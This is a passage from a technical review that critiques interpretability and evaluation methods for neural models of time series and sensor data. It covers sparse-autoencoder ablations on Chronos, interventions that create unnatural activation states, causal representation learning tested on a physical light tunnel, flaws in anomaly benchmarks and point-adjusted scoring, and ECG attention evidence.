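*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. Mishra trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features at each of six points in the model, then ablated single features by setting them to zero. He or she measured the effect on the ETT benchmark of electricity-transformer data using CRPS, an error score for probabilistic forecasts in which lower is better. All 392 ablations made the forecasts worse.

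| Place in the encoder | Ablations | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Block 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
| Block 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Block 23, larger test | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

Mishra concludes that every tested feature encodes information that the model uses and can't recover from the others. This is hard to believe given the last row, where the 200 rises have a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of only 0.03, so it made almost no difference which feature Mishra removed. Removing an inactive feature also can't change a forecast, yet each autoencoder uses just 64 of its features at a time, and only 54% of the features in block 23 were ever active.

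An error shared by all the ablations would explain the pattern. To remove a feature, Mishra replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature. If Mishra compared the results with the untouched model, every measured effect includes the error from imperfect reconstruction. The cumulative ablations also support this explanation. In the larger test, removing 200 features only changed CRPS from 3.59 to 3.58. If removing each feature alone really raised CRPS by 2.37, removing all 200 should have changed it by more than 0.01. In the smaller test, removing 64 features from block 23 even improved CRPS, from 3.62 to 2.73.

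Mishra suggests that the final encoder layer contains features that help with other kinds of data but not with this benchmark, and that it may hold redundant information. Either could explain why removing many features does no harm, but not why removing any single feature does. Running the model on the reconstruction with no feature removed would show whether the reconstruction itself causes the harm. Mueller and colleagues' method of adding back the reconstruction error would keep that error from affecting the results.

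The results for blocks 5 and 11 are more convincing, because removing a few features there did far more damage than removing the typical one. At block 11, the largest rise was about 30 times the median, and an effect shared by all removals can't produce such differences. These features probably matter to the forecasts.

Every ablation increased forecast error, but this isn't evidence that the features are specific, because the only measure was overall error on one benchmark. A feature that matters for everything would look the same as one that handles only sudden shifts. Mishra labelled features by correlating them with artificial signals and found 1,024 at block 11 for upward level shifts. A test of those labels would remove these features and compare the increase in error on series with level shifts and on purely seasonal series, then repeat the comparison after removing seasonality features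 instead. If removing any feature harmed forecasts for every kind of series, that would count against specialisation.

### States the network never reaches

All these interventions can put the network into a state that no signal would produce, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can make an unused component look important.

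Suppose a slot holds two numbers. The first is −1 for clean signals and +1 for drops, but the later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but the later layers would report a drop if it rose to 1. The network therefore doesn't use this slot to detect drops. Now the experimenter swaps only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2 from the drop signal into the clean one. The two states, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), differ by √2 along v, so the swap adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the clean state and gives (0, 1). The network then reports a drop, because the swap turned a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, into a change in the second, which normally never varies.

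A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily find such a combination. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and reported one in a layer that earlier work had found nearly irrelevant to that task.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that the proposed test, which removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores, can also reject sound explanations. In their example, a network copies its input x into the first and third of three hidden units and sets the second to 0. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so only the third unit carries the input to the output. Swapping that unit from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 correctly gives 5, but the test's version of the swap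 gives 1.8, so the unit fails. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the swaps in that layer produced the expected name at most 4.2% of the time.

Their counterexample shows that the test is too strict, but not that the diagonal swap reveals how the network detects drops. The swap correctly identifies something that could make the network report a drop, but this isn't what makes it report drops on real signals.

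The counterexample also contains an unnatural state that does no damage. After the swap, the first unit is 1 and the third is 5, which no input can produce, but the output ignores the first unit. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such departures from natural states harmless. They call a departure "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the test doesn't detect. They also prove that departures are hard to avoid. If natural states fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The same holds for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

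In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers can tell when an intervention works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The planted pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so switching them off shows which interventions depend on them. The distance between the altered state and the nearest natural one poorly predicted which interventions these were. On a task with gendered pronouns, its AUC was 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states.

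Liu and Chen did better by restricting each neuron in the later layers to the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range. When the pathway only combined ordinary values in an unusual way, the AUC in the three larger models was 0.39 to 0.70.

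The results also suggest that the problem is uncommon in some models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons when the search had to avoid the main causal direction. These figures exclude any pathways the detector misses. Optimised searches deserve the most suspicion, since 81–100% of their successes on the pronoun task used the planted pathways that the detector could identify.

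A check that takes less work is to swap the whole slot as well. In the example with the diagonal direction, replacing the entire clean state with (1, 0) changes nothing, which shows that the direction's apparent effect was misleading. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, recommend this comparison for every learned direction. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have three times the whole's effect only if the rest has −2 times that effect. They found roughly this for film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect, instead of maximising its own, removed most of the excess.

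Steering often moves a model even further from its natural states. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the two models they tested. Steering at the natural scale did very little. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, almost no steered state matches one that a prompt could produce. Similarly, a signal encoder that smoothly maps 1,000 samples to eight slots of 128 numbers can reach at most a 1,000-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space, so nearly every arbitrary edit leaves that surface. A departure of 77 times the natural change probably matters, though a slight one may not.

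Injected faults can help keep edits closer to the model's natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that steering a language model in a straight line gave outputs unlike the intended ones, while following the curve of its natural states kept them much closer to the target. With synthetic signals, the experimenter can record such a curve directly by deepening the drop in small steps and storing the value of slot 2 at each step. Writing those values into the clean run, in order, changes the slot only in ways that real drops do. The new values may still combine unnaturally with the other slots. The experimenter can check this by replacing all the slots at once and comparing the effects.

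## Whether results on synthetic signals carry over to real ones

A network can pass every test described so far on artificial signals and still fail on recordings from a real sensor. Checking for this requires real data with known causes, which is rare outside purpose-built equipment. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used such equipment to test three methods designed to recover the factors behind images and sensor readings. All three failed, although one had done well on simulated data from the same setup.

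### A light tunnel with known settings

The equipment is a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera that views it through two rotating polarisers. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the polarisers, θ₁ and θ₂. A computer controls all five, so the researchers know the exact settings behind every image. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the lamp's brightness until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers scale the light by cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). Other sensors measure the light intensity, the lamp's current and the two angles.

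For two of the methods, Gamella and colleagues drew the settings from a causal model in which some settings influence others. They collected 10,000 images without intervention and another 10,000 under each of five interventions that shifted the average of one setting.

They also built a simulator that computes the sensor readings from physical formulas. It generates the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 photographs from the tunnel. The simulator always produces the same image for the same settings, while the camera doesn't.

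| Method and score | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method, MCC (higher is better) | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive method, errors in the causal graph (lower is better) | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS, R² of each factor from its own latents (higher is better) | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS, highest R² from another factor's latents (lower is better) | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The contrastive method compares data with and without interventions. Its MCC, the average correlation between matched factors and latents, fell from 0.891 on simulated images to 0.285 on real ones. Latents that captured one of the five factors perfectly and nothing about the others would score about 0.2. Tuning didn't raise the average score above 0.36 in a search over 54 combinations of training settings.

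The other two methods did about equally badly on both kinds of data. CITRIS learns from sequences of images and is told which factor someone intervened on at each step. The multiview method learns from pairs of measurements and should keep only the factors that affect both. For example, the lamp's colours affect both the camera image and the first two light sensors, but the polariser angles affect only the image. The method recovered the colours with an R² of about 0.7 to 0.9, but it also kept the polariser angle θ₂, with an R² of about 0.6. Correlations between the settings would produce some of the R² for θ₂ even if the method worked. When the second measurement was an angle sensor, the R² for the angle was mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, although the sensor's reading is almost a linear function of the angle.

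The three methods failed to recover the factors without labels, although the images contained the necessary information. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the five settings with an R² of 0.976, or 0.914 on the images made for CITRIS. When the researchers trained the multiview method's image encoder with labels, it recovered both angles with an R² of 0.993.

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In both that version and the one published in conference proceedings, Gamella and colleagues conclude that all three methods fail.

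Only the contrastive method's results provide evidence of a gap between simulated and real data, because the other two methods had already failed on the simulator. The researchers had first run each method on data like those in its original paper, to rule out bugs. The two methods' later failures on the simulator suggest that success may not carry over even from one artificial dataset to another.

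### What noise did to the contrastive method

The tunnel's noise comes mainly from the lamp and the sensors. The lamp controls its brightness by switching on and off about 2,000 times a second, which interferes with the camera. The polariser angles change the relative strength of the two noise sources, so the noise depends on the factors. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* notes that researchers can remove additive noise, x = g(s) + noise, before applying its theory, but this step doesn't cover noise that depends on the factors. The contrastive method's theory can also be extended to additive noise, but its code assumes there is none.

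Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. They suggest that it has to detect the effect of each intervention, which is a delicate statistical problem, and that noise may hide those effects.

Noise is a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The simulator also smooths out fine details, including some reflections from the polariser frames. These may matter because the dimming depends only on the difference between the two angles. Angles of 10° and 40° dim the light as much as 50° and 80°, so an encoder has to find the individual angles from subtler details. Averaging 100 photographs at each setting would reduce random noise to about a tenth while keeping those details. If the contrastive method then scored close to 0.891, noise would be the likely cause. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would also test this explanation.

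Newer theory still leaves out this kind of noise. In their 2026 theorem, Acartürk and colleagues treat the signal as an exact function of the factors, and they used simulated robot videos.

### When failure is more informative than success

Gamella and colleagues argue that only a negative result on their system is truly informative. A method meant for many real systems should work on one this simple, so failure there counts against the method. Success is weaker evidence, because most real systems are harder.

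Later work on the same tunnel supports the second half of the argument. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) tested methods that trace a disturbance to its cause, using 52 cases with known causes. When the true cause was among the measured variables, a method called RCG scored 100%. When that variable was hidden and the methods had to identify everything it directly affected, RCG fell to 50%, another method fell from 90% to 69%, and the paper's own method barely changed, from 88% to 87%. RCG's perfect score therefore didn't carry over even to a harder task on the same equipment.

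The argument applies less well to injected faults because it assumes that the test is easier than real use in every respect that matters. The tunnel roughly meets this condition, and the researchers trained each method on data from the tunnel itself. A fault test, however, often uses a network that has already finished training, and a rectangular drop may look unlike anything in its training data. A slot that follows real dropouts could then ignore the injected one.

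The following probabilities are made up, but they illustrate the difference. Suppose half of all candidates work on real data.

| | Simple real system | Unrealistic injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of candidates that work on real data | 95% | 70% |
| Pass rate of candidates that don't | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of working on real data after a pass | 70% | 64% |
| Probability of working on real data after a failure | 8% | 33% |

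Failing the first test lowers the probability from 50% to 8%, a much larger change than passing it causes. With the unrealistic fault, passing and failing are about equally informative, and neither is decisive. Making that fault resemble confirmed real ones would restore much of the difference between how informative failing and passing are.

The argument also depends on the claim being tested. One clear failure refutes the claim that a training penalty gives every factor its own slot. The lay summary by Li and colleagues makes the weaker claim that slots can specialise, which one failure doesn't refute and one well-controlled success is enough to establish.

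Training on synthetic data can also carry over to the tunnel. *CDFM* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on artificial data that did well at working out which of the tunnel's variables cause which. However, it received the measured variables directly and didn't have to extract them from images, which the three earlier methods had trouble doing. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses simulation for a more limited purpose, to choose which experiments to give its model. The researchers compared seven combinations of experiments on simulated data and fixed their choice before evaluating the model on real measurements, so the real data didn't influence that choice.

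### Detailed simulations

Detailed simulations offer a middle ground, with complicated images whose factors are still known. *CausalVerse* contains about 200,000 images and a large set of videos, made with 3D graphics and physics software. Its 24 scenes include falling objects, robots and traffic. The researchers tested four unsupervised methods on three scenes showing physical processes, such as a cylinder compressing a spring. For comparison, they also trained a model with the true factor values:

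| Method | Average MCC | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the unsupervised methods captured most of the information about the factors but didn't give each factor its own latent. Two of them, Contrastive Learning and Multiview, are designed to recover only groups of factors, so their low MCC doesn't mean they failed at that. In one setting of a later paper, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), a contrastive objective also reached a high R² (0.92) but an MCC of only 0.36.

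The main advantage of simulation is that researchers can satisfy or break one assumption at a time. Sufficient Change needs data from many different environments, but the scenes in the table had only four views. When the researchers generated a new version of the spring scene with enough views, its MCC clearly improved. In another test, they gave the method wrong environment labels and its R² fell to −6.77, which means its squared error was nearly eight times that of always guessing the average.

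*CausalVerse* acknowledges that its data lack natural noise such as variation between sensors. If noise caused the contrastive method to fail in the light tunnel, the method could have passed a test on a realistic-looking simulation without noise.

### Faults added to real recordings

Experimenters can get real noise by injecting the fault into a real recording. The background includes the sensor's quirks and anything else that happened that day, but the experimenter still knows where the added fault is. The paired test still works because the original recording serves as the control. The EEG benchmark used by Bindra and Panwar mixes in a recorded artifact instead of an invented one.

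A real background can already contain unlabelled faults. Suppose 2% of the windows contain a dropout and the experimenter injects dropouts into a random 1% of all windows. A perfect dropout detector would flag 2.98% of the windows, but only 1% would carry a label, so its precision would appear to be 34%. Comparing each altered window with its original mostly avoids this problem, because any existing fault is in both versions.

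An injected fault must also affect the noise in the same way as the real fault. Li and colleagues' artificial drops temporarily lower the signal, and if the drop is added to the signal, the background noise continues during it. A disconnected sensor that reports a constant zero has no noise. A slot that responds to unnaturally flat stretches would therefore detect the disconnected sensor but not the artificial drop. A slot that responds to low values would detect the drop, but it could miss the disconnected sensor if the signal normally varies around zero. Injecting both a noisy drop and a constant zero would distinguish the two slots.

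Injecting synthetic anomalies works better for sensor faults than for changes in the body or machine being measured. An experimenter can imitate a loose electrode by altering the recorded trace, but adding a convincing heart block would require physiologically consistent changes to the timing and shape of every affected beat in all the leads.

### Problems with anomaly benchmarks

Real recordings with existing labels are an alternative, but the labels may be poor. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued in 2021 that popular benchmarks for time series contained many anomalies that were trivial to find, mislabelled or unrealistically frequent. They also found that anomalies often came near the end of a series, which would reward a detector for guessing points near the end.

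Several 2026 benchmarks described earlier, including *FactoryBench*, *MATERO-RCA*, *SMKC* and *TS-Haystack*, avoid some of these problems by controlling where their anomalies come from. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the anomalies may still not resemble those in ordinary use.

Older datasets and scoring rules remain in use. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a network on eight datasets, including widely used ones from a water-treatment testbed, company servers and NASA spacecraft. It scored the network with point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it.

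Point adjustment can make random guessing look good because it counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if any point in it is flagged. Suppose a detector flags 1% of all points at random, and anomalies come in stretches of 100 points. The probability of flagging at least one point in a stretch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If 12% of all points are anomalous, the adjusted precision is about 0.90 and the F1 score is 0.74. Without the adjustment, F1 would be about 0.02. On the water-treatment data, where 12% of the test points are anomalous, the best F1 that Kim and colleagues report is 0.75. The comparison is rough because real attacks vary in length, but a paper that reports an adjusted score should also report the score of a random detector.

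Even a reliable detection score wouldn't show that a network has separated the causes. When Kim and colleagues replaced the part of their network intended to disentangle the latents, F1 fell from 0.753 to 0.745 on the water-treatment data and from 0.712 to 0.525 on another industrial dataset. This is evidence that the part helps detection on those datasets. To show that its latents follow different causes, researchers would need to compare the latents with known causes.

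### One heart-block recording and three busy slots

Li and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their network's slots are meaningful on real heart signals. The first is a single ECG from someone with right bundle branch block, a condition in which the electrical signal reaches the right side of the heart late. They explain that its hallmark is an M-shaped QRS complex, the tall spike in each heartbeat, in lead V1. They show that the slot with the most weight attends to the QRS complex, and conclude that the network relies on clinically relevant features.

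The text describes an M shape in lead V1, but the figure shows lead V6. The two leads record from different places on the chest, so the figure can't show that M shape. V6 has its own textbook sign of this block, a broad S wave, which Li and colleagues don't mention. If the network combines all 12 leads in each patch, its attention marks moments in time and doesn't distinguish between leads. The highlighted moments would then be the same in V1, but the figure still wouldn't show that the network had recognised the M shape.

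A correct figure would have the same main weakness, because every normal heartbeat also has a QRS complex, which is usually the largest and sharpest part of the trace. A slot that responds to signal energy or steep edges would highlight it in healthy people too. Recordings from healthy people would show whether the slot responds differently to right bundle branch block, and recordings of left bundle branch block, which also widens the QRS complex, would show whether any difference is specific to the right side.

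The other evidence is how the classifier weights the eight slots. It puts nearly all the weight on three slots for ECGs but spreads it more broadly for EEGs. Li and colleagues interpret this as the network adapting to the signal's complexity, so that a few slots hold the heartbeat's main features and the rest stay inactive.

But a slot with a low classifier weight may still hold information that the decoder needs and the classifier doesn't use. The three high-weight slots could also each contain the same mixture of factors. And a network with six slots did clearly worse than one with eight on the same ECG data, though it should have done nearly as well if the five low-weight slots were dispensable. Those slots may possibly help during pre-training by absorbing variation that the high-weight slots would otherwise have to encode. Replacing the five with their average values in the trained network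 would show whether the classifier needs them.

### A clinical test with overlapping conditions

A better clinical test would use two conditions that can occur separately or together. Right bundle branch block and atrial fibrillation would be a good pair, because the first mainly changes the shape of each beat and the second makes the rhythm irregular. Li and colleagues criticise older networks for mixing rhythm with shape. Cardiologists who haven't seen the network's output would label both conditions in every recording, and the recordings would then fall into four groups: neither condition, each alone, and both.

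The ECG dataset, as Li and colleagues used it, wouldn't be enough to test whether results on synthetic signals carry over to real ones. Each sample has only one of five diagnostic labels, so the labels can't record two conditions at once. The samples are also only 250 time steps long. At usual ECG sampling rates, that covers a few heartbeats at most, which is too short to judge whether a rhythm is irregular.

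For each slot, researchers would choose one number to summarise its response and compute the interaction from the group averages:

average(both) − average(block only) − average(fibrillation only) + average(neither).

An interaction near zero would mean that each condition shifts the slot by the same amount whether or not the other is present. As with injected faults, the researchers would also need to run the single-condition checks and do the final test on new patients, preferably from a different hospital.

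The groups contain different people, so the comparison is less precise than one between matched signals. The test would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% level. If each condition affected 5% of patients independently, one in 400 would have both, and finding 125 would require screening about 50,000 people. The dataset's 17,596 people would include about 44 such patients. Researchers would also have to account for differences in age, heart rate and recording equipment between the groups. Some patients have fibrillation only some of the time, and comparing their own recordings with and without it would remove many of these differences.

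Sensor faults are easier to test in people because researchers can cause them safely. They could loosen an electrode at recorded times in volunteers with and without a heart block. This would produce real dropouts, along with the noise and movement that artificial dropouts leave out. A slot that tracks dropouts should respond to the loose electrode in both groups, and a slot that tracks the heart block should differ between the groups while the electrode is firmly attached.
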